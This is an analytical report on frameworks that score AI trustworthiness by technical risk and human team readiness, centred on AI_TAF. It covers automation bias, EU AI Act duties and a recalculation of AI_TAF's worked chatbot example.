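# Assessing AI trustworthiness by technical risk and human readiness together

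## What the frameworks assess, and who has to be ready

AI trustworthiness assessment means judging whether an AI system merits the trust people place in it. Most methods assess how accurate, robust, fair and secure the system is, and whether people can understand its output. Some also assess the people around the system, and treat an untrained team or an unprepared supervisor as part of the risk. *AI_TAF* (2025), for example, is a European method that adjusts technical risk by the maturity of the responsible team.

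A hypothetical hospital shows why the assessment should include people. The hospital buys a tool that reads scans and says whether a disease is present. The tool is right on 950 of every 1,000 scans. A clinician sees each answer and makes the final diagnosis, but cannot tell which 50 answers are wrong because they look just like the other 950. If the clinician accepts every answer, all 50 errors remain. If the clinician grows uneasy and overrules one answer in ten at random, that corrects about 5 errors and creates about 95 new ones.

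| What the clinician does | Tool's errors caught (of 50) | Correct answers overruled (of 950) | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrules one in ten at random | 5 | 95 | 140 |
| Can usually tell when the tool is wrong | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Catches as many errors, but distrusts the tool | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The tool is the same in every row and would score 95% each time if tested alone, so the differences come from the clinician. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician catches and *w* the share of its correct answers that the clinician wrongly overrules, then the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. The clinician improves on the tool only if *c* is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times *w*. That multiple is 19 for this tool and 99 for a tool that is right 99% of the time, so the clinician's job gets harder as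 the tool gets better.

### The basic terms

*Trustworthiness* is the degree to which a system merits trust. It covers accuracy, robustness, fairness, security and explainability, and whether people can oversee the system. *Trust* is a state of the user, which Law, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) define as the belief that the system will be helpful and safe in a given scenario. They call trust calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. The corresponding behaviour is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Only the clinician in the third row comes close to appropriate reliance.

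Writers in this field do not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. In *Towards a Human-Centric AI Trustworthiness Risk Management Framework*, Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues (2024) first define trustworthiness by properties of the system such as reliability, safety and accountability, but later call an artefact trustworthy if people perceive it as capable, honest and kind. The second definition measures trust, and a likeable tool could meet it while being wrong.

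The European Union's AI Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). In the hospital, the clinician's skill changes the probability of harm, while its severity depends largely on the disease.

A *control* is any technical, procedural or social measure that reduces a risk. Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues include social controls (awareness campaigns, training and efforts to change behaviour) alongside technical changes to the system. They also mention *ethical reflection*, which means deliberately examining whom a system may harm and which values conflict in its use. Developers often bring in ethicists for this.

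*Human oversight* is a person's ability to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system in use. The best-known threat to it is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that aviation researchers documented the bias long before current AI. It lists many suspected causes, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, poor training, weak accountability for outcomes and the way an interface presents information. Some of these causes lie with the tool, some with the person and some with the employer, which is one reason "readiness" has come to mean several things.

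### Three things called human readiness

**Readiness of the technology for its users.** Here the assessor rates the product. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) sets out a scale from level 1 to level 4 for each of five dimensions: performance; bias and robustness; transparency; safety and security; and usability. At level 1, users receive nothing substantive to help them decide how far to trust the system. Level 2 requires basic steps to characterise the system, and level 3 requires a systematic analysis. Level 4 adds consideration of the human and the AI working as a team, but the paper describes that level as perhaps aspirational for most systems, so many assessments will not cover the human-AI team. Human readiness levels, a nine-step scale of how ready a technology is for safe human use, also rate the product.

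**Maturity of the responsible team.** The assessor rates a group of people and how they work. *AI_TAF* is based on the premise that trust in AI requires rigorously assessing the people involved in a system's lifecycle, and that teams cannot provide effective oversight until their maturity improves. It takes its team score from *trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025), a questionnaire that measures the maturity of human oversight.

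**Competence of the individual user or supervisor.** The assessor examines what one person can do at the moment of decision. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says effective oversight depends on reducing automation bias and training supervisors in how AI works and where it fails. The paper also matches oversight to risk, with real-time oversight for high-risk uses, regular review for medium-risk ones and tracing after the fact for the rest. It would let people relax their oversight while the system performs as expected. This looks risky where errors are rare. The hospital tool gives 19 correct answers for each wrong one, so the clinician will usually have just seen several correct answers before an error.

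A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some evidence on the gap between product and user, from a study in which 63 people tried an AI assistant for systematic literature reviews. The assistant required them to confirm its output at certain points. Participants rated its usability well. Yet after only a short session, 22 of the 63 (34.9%) rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5, though the average was 3.02, about neutral. The researchers suggest that the fluency and confident tone that make an assistant pleasant may also make users less inclined to check. The study relied on what people said about their trust, and did not count missed errors or compare different checkpoint designs. Still, it shows that a confirmation button and a good usability score do not establish that anyone is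 checking. This also matters for the proposal by Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues to count user satisfaction when evaluating trustworthiness.

Team scores can also miss the individual, so an assessor has to know whose readiness a score describes before using it. The team responsible for the scan reader may be the vendor's engineers or the hospital's IT department. Its members may document everything, run regular reviews and answer a questionnaire honestly, while a temporary doctor who has never seen the tool works the night shift. Conversely, an experienced radiologist may catch the errors of a product whose makers were careless. Even a skilled clinician cannot use that skill with only two minutes per scan, or without authority to depart from the tool's answer.

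### The guidelines behind the frameworks

Much of the European work goes back to an expert group that the European Commission set up. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, recount the steps. In 2019 the group published guidelines under which trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The guidelines turn these into seven requirements:

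- human agency and oversight, so that people can make their own decisions and supervise the system
- robustness and safety, including resistance to attacks
- privacy and sound management of data
- transparency about the system and its decisions
- fairness, which includes diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the wellbeing of society and the environment
- accountability for the system and its results

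In 2020 the group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which turns the seven requirements into checklists that organisations fill in about their own systems. Papademas and colleagues object that such self-assessment is subjective and propose a partly algorithmic alternative. They also compared the requirements with the principles that recur across ten earlier literature reviews, and most matched. A notable exception was professional responsibility, which concerns the people around a system. It was among the most frequent principles in the reviews but is not one of the seven requirements.

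The main American source is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use. It divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and accountability; *map* covers the context of use and the risks that arise there; *measure* covers testing and tracking; *manage* covers deciding which risks to treat, and treating them. Two items under *map* concern people directly. Organisations should define, assess and document their processes for ensuring that operators are proficient with the system and for human oversight, though NIST sets no minimum standard for either.

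The combined frameworks are designed to fill this gap. *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (2024) criticises existing work on AI risk management for neglecting human factors and offering no metrics for human or social threats. The criticism about metrics is stronger. NIST does consider operators, but an organisation that follows its items ends up with a documented process and no agreed number to use in a risk calculation. Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues set out to add users' attitudes and values to the NIST framework, though their proposal was theoretical at that stage.

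### What EU law requires in December 2026

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it in their work. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Four articles matter here, three of which apply only to high-risk systems.

**Article 9, risk management.** Providers must manage risks continuously throughout the system's life. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page limits this to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Providers must also consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* presents the article as requiring providers to estimate both technical and human risks, which goes beyond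 the text. The text addresses human behaviour through foreseeable misuse and the deployer's expected training. It seems to exclude risks such as an understaffed night shift, which a provider cannot remove through design.

**Article 14**, on human oversight, requires providers to build and supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override the output, and stop the system safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). This is close to requiring that the technology be ready for its users. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between the provider's duty to enable awareness of automation bias and where the bias occurs, which is the deployer's workplace, where workload and organisation help to cause it. They also warn that providers may treat the duty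 as a simple notice to users, and that too much emphasis on the bias could lead people to overrule correct answers. The last row of the table shows the harm that overruling correct answers can do.

**Article 26, deployers' duties.** Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Of the four articles, it comes closest to addressing individual competence, but it gives no method for deciding how much competence is necessary.

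**Article 4, on AI literacy,** has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this requirement. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Legislators gave the compliance burden, particularly on smaller firms, as a reason. A record of a training course may therefore satisfy Article 4 while showing an assessor very little about what the staff can do.

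The Omnibus also postponed Articles 9, 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as those in education or asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under the product safety laws in Annex I. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the later date is the likely one for the scan reader. Two further provisions could narrow the duties:

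- Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can shrink. Article 26 is not in that range.

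For now, then, Article 4 is the only one of the four that binds the hospital.

### The kinds of evidence

Whether a readiness score reflects risk is an empirical question, which researchers have approached in several ways. Working through a method on paper can show whether its scores are consistent and how much the human part changes the result, but not whether the result matches actual harm. Questionnaires and surveys record what people believe or report about their own preparation. Controlled experiments come closest to measuring *c* and *w*, because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong, but it is unclear whether people would behave the same way on a busy ward.

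Case reports from diagnostic tools and vehicles can show that a particular failure happens and how it unfolds, but seldom how often. Records of systems in use can provide frequencies and evidence of real harm, though they rarely separate the effect of training from everything else that changed. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it is hard to prove automation bias occurred at all outside the laboratory, because the correct decision is often unknown.

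## How AI_TAF scores a system and its team in six phases

AI_TAF ranks the risks of an AI system part by part, then adjusts each risk for the maturity of the team responsible. Eleni Seralidou, Kitty Kioskli, Theofanis Fotis and Nineta Polemi published *AI_TAF* in June 2025. All four work for trustilio, an Amsterdam company that owns trustSense, a tool for measuring the team maturity that AI_TAF counts. The European Union funded the work through FAITH, a research project on trustworthy AI.

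The six phases follow ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information security risks. AI_TAF also draws on the NIST framework and on guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its vocabulary reflects this background. The parts of an AI system, such as its models, algorithms and datasets, are *assets*, and anything that could damage their trustworthiness is a *threat*. AI_TAF also includes an optional score for attackers.

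In 2024, Kioskli, Polemi and colleagues planned a more ambitious assessment of the human side in a forerunner to AI_TAF. They wanted to estimate social risks through experiments, interventions and conversations with users, and to profile people by traits such as personality, technical awareness and motivation. AI_TAF instead gives each team one five-level score, called tAIP. This is easier to use in a calculation but provides less information about what each person would do when the system fails.

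### What has to be in place first

The assessment rests on several assumptions:

- The infrastructure that hosts the AI system is secure, for example because it has certification under the security standard ISO 27001. The system is either isolated or connected only to an equally protected environment.
- The data sources are certified, so that nobody has corrupted the training data.
- Every asset has an owner, meaning a team that is responsible for overseeing it. One team may own several assets.
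- One designated person, the risk assessor, leads the work with input from others.

A hospital that buys a scan reader may struggle to meet the second assumption, because it usually cannot inspect the vendor's training data. The risk formula has no term for unmet assumptions, so someone has to check them separately.

### Phase 1: setting the scope

The assessor picks the system and one stage of its life, such as development or operation. For that stage, they record the system's purpose, map how its assets depend on each other, and list the existing controls that protect them. They repeat the whole assessment for other stages.

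The assessor then names the team that owns each asset. An owner can be any team or single person that designs, develops, integrates, uses or operates the asset. Under this definition, once the hospital is using the scan reader, its owner could be either the radiologists who read its answers or the IT staff who keep it running, and the two groups could score very differently.

The next step is to rate the system's criticality, which applies to all its assets. The levels refer to the EU's AI Act and to NIS2, the EU cybersecurity directive for essential and important services.

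| Criticality | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Very High | High-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act, or an extreme threat to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| High | A significant threat to health, safety or rights, or use by an operator of essential services to deliver a service in Annex I of NIS2 |
| Substantial | A notable risk of harm, or use by such an operator to support a service in Annex II of NIS2 |
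| Medium | A moderate risk to rights or wellbeing, or a part in an Annex II service, possibly under another kind of operator |
| Low | Little or no risk |

The scan reader would rate Very High, assuming that it is a high-risk medical device.

The assessor scores the people last. In workshops, the assessor rates how well each owner team fits statements about matters such as ethics, resilience, collaboration, technical proficiency and compliance. Technical and non-technical teams have separate questionnaires. The assessor averages the ratings within each dimension, weights the dimensions by their relevance to the organisation, and converts the total into one of five tAIP levels. The developers consider individual assessment most useful where users are diverse and unvetted. They suggest a score for the team or the whole organisation may be enough where staff are already trained.

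### Phases 2 to 4: threat, impact and vulnerability

The assessor now gives each asset three scores for each threat, all on scales from 1 to 5.

| Score | Threat: how often it occurs | Impact: effect on the dimensions of trustworthiness | Vulnerability: share of available controls in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Very High | Twice a year | Severe, on all of them | None |
| 4, High | Once a year | Substantial, on most | Up to 40% |
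| 3, Substantial | Once every 2 years | Moderate, on many | 40–60% |
| 2, Medium | Once every 5 years | Minimal, on some | 60–80% |
| 1, Low | Once every 10 years | Negligible | 80–99% |

**Phase 2, threat.** The assessor finds threats in public catalogues, such as those of ENISA and OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. They include technical threats such as data poisoning, where someone plants bad examples in the training data, and social ones such as phishing. The assessor uses logs and past incidents to determine how often each has happened, and also considers conditions in the sector and new methods of attack. For example, if someone could tamper with scans so that the hospital's tool misreads them, and the assessor estimates from records that this happens once every two years, the threat score is 3.

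**Phase 3, impact.** The assessor rates the threat's effect on each relevant dimension of trustworthiness and takes the average. If tampering scores 5 for accuracy, 4 for robustness and 3 for fairness, the impact is 4. Averaging can hide a serious harm, such as a patient's wrong diagnosis, because a threat that scores 5 for accuracy and 1 for two other dimensions averages only 2.3. If necessary, the assessor also writes a report on the legal, financial and reputational consequences for the organisation.

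**Phase 4, vulnerability.** The assessor compares the controls in place with those the catalogues recommend against the threat. If the catalogues list ten controls against tampering and the hospital has three, the vulnerability score is 4. A weak control improves the score as much as a strong one because the scale only counts controls. Penetration tests and vulnerability scans can reveal further technical weaknesses.

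### Phase 5: calculating the risk

The basic risk score is the product of the three numbers:

*R* = *T* × *V* × *I*

Here *T* is threat, *V* is vulnerability and *I* is impact. The result lies between 1 and 125 and falls into one of four bands:

- 1–24: Low
- 25–50: Medium
- 51–75: High
- 76–125: Very High

For tampering with scans, *R* = 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, which is a Medium risk.

The scan reader has the highest criticality level, but the formula does not include criticality. It affects the result only if the assessor uses stricter scales, which the framework allows but does not require. *AI_TAF* gives examples for systems of Very High criticality: a threat could score 5 if it occurs twice in ten years, and vulnerability could score 5 unless at least 80–90% of the controls are in place. On those scales, the same facts give 5 × 5 × 4 = 100, a Very High risk. Two careful assessors could therefore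 rate the hospital's risk two bands apart before considering the team.

The developers describe *R* as an index for ranking risks, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of harm. They tell assessors to report the three components with the product, because very different risks can have the same score. A frequent threat with little impact (*T* = 5, *V* = 4, *I* = 1) and a rare one with severe impact (*T* = 1, *V* = 4, *I* = 5) both score 20.

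#### Adjusting for the team

The assessor then moves the risk by one level according to the owner team's tAIP:

- If tAIP is Medium or higher, the risk goes down one level.
- If tAIP is below Medium, the risk goes up one level.

Medium is the second-lowest of the five levels, because Substantial lies between Medium and High. Only a team at the lowest level raises the risk. The table shows what each level means, how it affects the hospital's Medium risk, and what the framework recommends for the team.

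| tAIP level | State of the team | Medium risk becomes | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High (5) | Generally meets the requirements in all areas | Low | Regular training to keep the level, recognition of shared achievements |
| High (4) | Generally meets them, with a few areas to improve | Low | Better training, more collaboration between teams, closer adherence to ethical standards and company policy |
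| Substantial (3) | Partially meets them | Low | Structured training, mentoring, a policy on access and logging |
| Medium (2) | Has significant gaps | Low | Intensive workshops, a focus on ethical compliance, strict logging, only the access that each job needs |
| Low (1) | Faces substantial challenges | High | Comprehensive retraining, progress checks, supervised practice, no access to the model without special permission |

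The Medium row is odd because Medium teams have significant gaps and restricted access, yet they get the same one-level reduction in risk as the best teams. A team that improves from Medium to Very High therefore gets no further reduction from this rule. All the benefit comes from improving from Low to Medium, which lowers the risk by two levels.

This affects how an organisation would spend its money. Suppose the hospital's team has a Low tAIP, so tampering is a High risk after adjustment. If the hospital added four technical controls, it would have seven out of ten, and *V* would fall from 4 to 2. The product would fall from 48 to 24, a Low risk, which the team's score would raise to Medium. If the hospital instead trained the team just enough to reach Medium, the product would stay at 48, but the adjusted risk would be Low. On paper, training is the better investment, even though the team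 would still have significant gaps and seven of the ten controls would still be missing. The developers call the one-level step a heuristic correction for comparing priorities, and the scores alone cannot show whether it matches any real difference in harm.

#### Adjusting for the attacker

The assessor can also compare the team with the system's likely attackers. This step is optional because it requires good intelligence about them, such as evidence from past criminal investigations. TrustSense can also produce the attacker score, based on investigators' answers to questions about an attacker's persistence, adaptability, expertise and resources. Attackers are rated from "insufficient" up to the level of a sophisticated expert who works across several sectors (Kioskli and colleagues).

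The rule, where tA is the attacker's level, is:

- If tAIP equals tA, the risk stays the same.
- If tAIP is higher than tA, the risk goes down one level.
- If tAIP is lower than tA, the risk goes up one level.

Here the upper tAIP levels do matter, because a Very High team can match an attacker who outclasses a Medium one.

It is unclear which risk level the assessor should start from. *AI_TAF* describes this step as a further refinement, which suggests starting from the level already adjusted for the team, but the printed formula, which the trustSense article repeats, starts from the original *R*. For a hospital team rated Substantial and an attacker rated High, starting from the original Medium risk gives High, while starting from the adjusted Low risk gives Medium. The paper's worked example, a customer-service chatbot for a small online shop, does not clearly settle the question because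 its table contains several inconsistencies.

### Phase 6: treating the risks

The organisation decides which risks to treat according to its *risk appetite*, the amount and type of risk it is willing to accept. The chatbot's owners, for instance, treat Very High risks at once, leave High risks until the following year and accept the rest.

The organisation can combine social and technical controls for the risks it treats. The social controls are the actions in the tAIP table. The technical controls come from the OWASP and ENISA catalogues or from software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which measures and reduces bias. The output is a documented list of proposed controls. The assessor returns to earlier phases when the system changes or new threats appear, and the organisation keeps a record of what it has learned.

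### The case for scoring people and system together

The developers say that other frameworks often treat trustworthiness as something that a system or its data has alone. They present trust instead as "a joint property of the AI system and its human stewards". (By "trust" they mean trustworthiness here.)

The developers argue that the human oversight features Article 14 requires achieve little unless people can use them. For example, a stop button doesn't help an operator who can't tell when to press it. They add that automation bias, tiredness and misunderstanding of the system are harder to monitor than threats to data or algorithms, yet often lead to serious failures. Attackers also exploit people through deception and phishing. A separate oversight checklist can record these weaknesses without changing any decision, so the developers include the team's score in the risk calculation,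 where it can change which risks the organisation treats first.

The premise is sound, as the hospital example showed, but it doesn't justify using one score to adjust every risk by the same amount. A clinician who is good at spotting misread scans can reduce the harm from tampering, but that skill does nothing to stop someone from stealing the model.

The developers acknowledge that the scoring is heuristic. They plan to test the team dimensions against behavioural and organisational data, agree on the maturity scale in workshops with AI teams, and compare the framework with others.

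### FAITH and its pilots

Much of this testing is meant to happen in FAITH, a four-year project that started in January 2024 and is coordinated from Heraklion, Greece. According to *Building trust in AI from development to deployment*, a page in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, FAITH plans to run large-scale pilots in seven domains: robotics, education, media, transport, healthcare, active ageing and industrial processes. Each is supposed to produce a report on trustworthiness in its sector.

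By the end of June 2025, FAITH had released a first version of the framework with more than 50 metrics and indicators, according to CORDIS's *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness*, the project's report on its first 18 months. It had also built three sets of tools. TrustGuard guides an assessor through the risk method, trustSense scores teams, and the AI Model Hub keeps records of models and data so that others can trace and audit them. People from all seven pilots had tried the method in workshops and dry runs. The pilots had started, but the project was still setting up infrastructure and deploying the AI systems.

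Some partners have since described their pilots. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF is working with Veas, the country's largest wastewater plant, on AI that helps remove nitrogen (SINTEF's *FAITH*). In Spain, Fundación Valenciaport, a port research foundation, is leading two pilots in which drones inspect port structures for damage.

In June 2026 the EU agency that manages such projects still wrote that FAITH's outcomes "will be tested" in the seven domains in a two-phase evaluation (HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026)). The project's public deliverables on CORDIS include the first version of the framework, the requirements for the pilots and an interim legal and ethical report, but no report of pilot results.

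#### A partial application in journalism

The most detailed application of AI_TAF from 2026 assesses a tool that helps journalists check facts and detect hate speech. In *Towards a Trustworthy AI Solution for Disinformation Detection* (2026), Tsalapati, Giotis and colleagues applied the first four phases to each of the tool's four components in turn. Most of them work at Athens Technology Center (ATC), the FAITH partner that developed TrustGuard, so this was not an independent test.

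For the impact phase, 75 media professionals in 17 workshops judged how badly different failures would affect a news business. They rated the impact of a loss of privacy as Very High, because journalists may give the tool unpublished investigations or confidential documents. They rated the impact of unfairness and of poor accuracy or robustness as High.

The threat phase relied much more on judgement. Records of incidents with such tools are scarce, so the developers and the risk assessor estimated how often each threat would occur from the research literature and the design of each component. For evasion, in which an attacker words an input so that the tool misjudges it, they chose "never" for the component that searches a local database of checked claims and once a year for the other three. They rated human error among the most frequent threats, at more than once a year for three components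 and once a year for the fourth. Examples included staff labelling database entries wrongly and using the hate-speech detector to look for sarcasm. The developers and assessor also expected staff to leave some security incidents unreported, partly for fear of blame.

A measure of human readiness should capture these problems, but the study left human vulnerabilities for later work and reported no team score. It also stopped before the risk calculation, so it does not show whether tAIP would have changed any priorities.

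The tool uses language models from an outside supplier, and its developers cannot retrain them or clean their training data. In the vulnerability phase, Tsalapati and colleagues list 22 different controls and mark 13 as not applicable for this reason or similar ones. They argue that the developers could still meet most of these 13 by making demands on the supplier, while a few, such as the integrity of the training data, depend on the supplier's assurances.

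AI_TAF bases vulnerability on the share of available controls in place, so the score depends on how the assessor treats those 13 controls. If the assessor counts them as missing, the developers can have at most 9 of 22 in place (41%), and the vulnerability score across the whole list cannot fall below 3. If the assessor leaves them out, the developers could reach the best score while the weaknesses in the supplier's models remain. A hospital using a scan reader bought from a supplier would face the same choice.

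ATC's *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework* reports related problems from FAITH and an earlier project. Many assessment tools still have trouble with generative AI, and non-technical users often don't understand the technical details enough to say which improvements they need. This lack of understanding directly affects the scores because the method relies on users to help judge impact.

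## The published AI_TAF example recalculated

*AI_TAF* gives the inputs and results for its worked example, the small online shop's chatbot, so a reader can redo the arithmetic. Three of the seven risk ratings do not follow from the inputs. Correcting them changes which threats the shop deals with. It also separates mistakes in the table from problems in the scoring rules, which would remain even if the table were correct.

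### The shop and its seven threats

The chatbot answers customers' questions, processes orders and gives troubleshooting instructions. Its criticality is Low, so the assessor uses the standard scales. The owners care about two dimensions of trustworthiness: robustness and fairness. One administrator runs the chatbot and counts as the team that owns it, with a tAIP of High. The attackers' sophistication is rated Very High, based on criminal investigations into earlier incidents.

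The shop has four controls in place: data validation, a data policy, security for the chatbot's programming interface, and encryption of sensitive data. The assessor gives each threat these scores for threat (*T*), vulnerability (*V*) and impact (*I*):

| Threat | What happens | *T* | *V* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Someone words an input to deceive the chatbot or get round its restrictions | 5 | 5 | 5 |
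| Data poisoning | Someone plants bad examples in the training data | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Model evasion | Someone words an input to slip past AI-based security, such as a spam filter | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Model extraction | Someone copies the model by sending it many queries | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Model inversion | Someone recovers private training data from the model's answers | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Inherited bias | The model picks up unfair patterns from its training data | 1 | 5 | 4 |
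| Overloading | Too many requests slow or crash the chatbot | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Some of these inputs are odd. The framework assumes certified training data, yet the assessor expects poisoning twice a year. Model extraction is theft and model inversion is a breach of privacy, but both get a High impact rating for robustness and fairness. The paper gives only one impact score per threat, so a reader cannot see how much robustness and fairness each contributed.

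The administrator's High tAIP is also surprising, because the shop has no controls against four of the seven threats. The administrator may be capable but lack the budget. Even so, the example suggests that a team can score well while its system is poorly protected.

### Three rows that do not match

Multiplying the scores gives the following results:

| Threat | Recalculated risk | Published risk |
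|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, Very High | 125, Very High |
| **Data poisoning** | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60, High | 80, Very High |
| **Model evasion** | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40, Medium | 24, Low |
| **Model extraction** | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, Medium | 32, Very High |
| Model inversion | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, Low | 16, Low |
| Inherited bias | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20, Low | 20, Low |
| Overloading | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, Medium | 30, Medium |

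The published example multiplies the model extraction scores correctly, but its label for the result is wrong because the Medium band runs from 25 to 50. For model evasion, the published calculation uses a vulnerability of 3, but the paper's vulnerability table gives 5. The correct value is 5 because the shop has none of the three controls that the example lists against evasion.

Data poisoning is less clear. The vulnerability table gives 3, but the published calculation uses 4. The example lists six controls against poisoning if "use of tools" counts as one, and five if it does not. The shop has two of them. Two out of six is 33%, which means a vulnerability of 4 and supports the published risk of 80. Two out of five is exactly 40%, the border between 3 and 4. The mistake may therefore be in the vulnerability table, not in the published risk.

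The published results also use two levels, Very Low and Substantial, that are not on the framework's four-band risk scale. For overloading, the attackers' sophistication raises the risk one level from Medium. The paper gives the result as Substantial, but the next level up on the four-band scale is High.

All of these are slips that a correction to the paper could fix.

### What the shop would do

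The shop uses the final risk levels, adjusted for the team and the attacker, to decide what to treat. It treats Very High risks now, postpones High risks until next year and accepts the rest. The administrator's High tAIP lowers each risk by one level, and the attackers' higher score then raises it by one. The table uses the recalculated risks and shows the last step starting from either the original risk *R* or the level already adjusted for the team. The published final levels are consistent with starting from *R*, if Substantial counts as the level above Medium.

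| Threat | Published | Recalculated, last step from *R* | Recalculated, last step from the team-adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Very High: treat now | Very High: treat now | Very High: treat now |
| Data poisoning | Very High: treat now | Very High: treat now | High: postpone |
| Model extraction | Very High: treat now | High: postpone | Medium: accept |
| Model evasion | Medium: accept | High: postpone | Medium: accept |
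| Overloading | Substantial: accept | High: postpone | Medium: accept |
| Model inversion | Medium: accept | Medium: accept | Medium: accept |
| Inherited bias | Medium: accept | Medium: accept | Medium: accept |

In the published version, the shop treats three threats now and accepts the other four. If the last step starts from *R*, it should treat two, postpone three and accept two. Under the other reading, it treats only manipulation and postpones only data poisoning. (If the risk from data poisoning is really 80, the shop treats that now under both readings.)

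The wrong label for model extraction has the most practical effect. It would lead the shop to spend money this year on preventing the theft of its model. Meanwhile, the shop would accept the risk of overloading, even though it has no controls against it and overloading could stop customers from placing orders.

Few small shops will have the threat intelligence that the optional attacker step requires. Without that step, the administrator's score lowers manipulation to High and data poisoning to Medium, and the other five threats end up Low. The shop would then treat none of the threats this year, even though manipulation has the highest possible score on all three scales.

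#### What the administrator's score contributes

If the last step starts from *R*, the earlier adjustment for the team has no effect on the final level. The administrator's tAIP then affects that level only through the comparison with the attackers. Since the attackers are rated Very High, any lower tAIP for the administrator raises the risk by one level, so training the administrator from Low to High would not change the shop's plan.

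If the last step starts from the team-adjusted level, the team's score counts twice. Suppose the attackers were rated Low and the administrator only Medium. The manipulation risk would fall from Very High to High because of the team's rating, and then to Medium because that rating is higher than the attackers'. The shop would then accept a threat that occurs twice a year, has a severe impact and has no controls against it. The developers could clarify which formula they meant, but each has a drawback.

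Three of the four developers had earlier proposed a formula without this ambiguity. Kioskli, Seralidou and Polemi (2024), in *A Practical Human-Centric Risk Management (HRM) Methodology*, multiply *T* × *V* × *I* by a score for the attacker and divide by a score for the user. The five levels score 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0. The shop's attackers would score 10 and its administrator 8, so each risk would rise by a quarter. With a user at the second-lowest level, each risk would be five times the original. Every improvement above that level lowers the risk, which is not true of tAIP. But a user at the lowest level scores 0, and because the formula cannot divide by zero, it gives no result for the users who most need to be assessed. An attacker at the lowest level makes every risk zero. Moving the risk up or down one level, as *AI_TAF* does, avoids both problems but loses most of the detail.

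The attacker step also applies to threats that have no attacker. Inherited bias comes from the training data, and nobody has to exploit it. In the published example, its rating still rises from Low to Medium because the shop's attackers are sophisticated.

A later application raises a similar question about the team adjustment. *An Empirical Study of Assessing and Mitigating Trustworthiness of Educational AI* (Anagnostopoulou, Grammatikos and colleagues, 2026) applies all six phases to a platform for teaching science in secondary schools, as part of the FAITH project. The platform has three AI components: a conversational tutor, a classifier of student performance and a system that recommends changes to lessons. The risk assessors rated the maturity of the teachers, the platform's main users, as Very High, and also rated human error as a Very High risk for all three components.

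The printed rule lowers every risk by one level when the team is rated Very High, so no risk could remain Very High without an attacker. Perhaps the assessors reported the risks before adjustment, or treated a less mature group as the owner. The paper does not give the input scores or show the adjustment, so readers cannot tell whether the teachers' score affected anything. The risk level also did not always determine what the project did next. The assessors rated bias in the recommendations as Very High, but the project postponed five fairness controls for that component because it had no demographic data on the students.

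### What the formula does with every possible input

Three scores from 1 to 5 can combine in 125 ways. Calculating all of them shows how the bands behave before and after the team adjustment:

| Risk level | Before adjustment | Team at Medium or higher | Team at Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77 | 108 | 0 |
| Medium | 31 | 10 | 77 |
| High | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| Very High | 7 | 0 | 17 |

The counts show how hard it is to reach the upper levels, but they do not predict how many risks an organisation will find, because real threats will not be spread evenly over these combinations. A risk is Very High only if all three scores are at least 4 and at least one is 5. With a team at Medium or higher, no combination is Very High until the assessor considers the attacker. An organisation that used the shop's rule but skipped the attacker step would therefore never treat any risk immediately, unless its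 team was at the lowest level.

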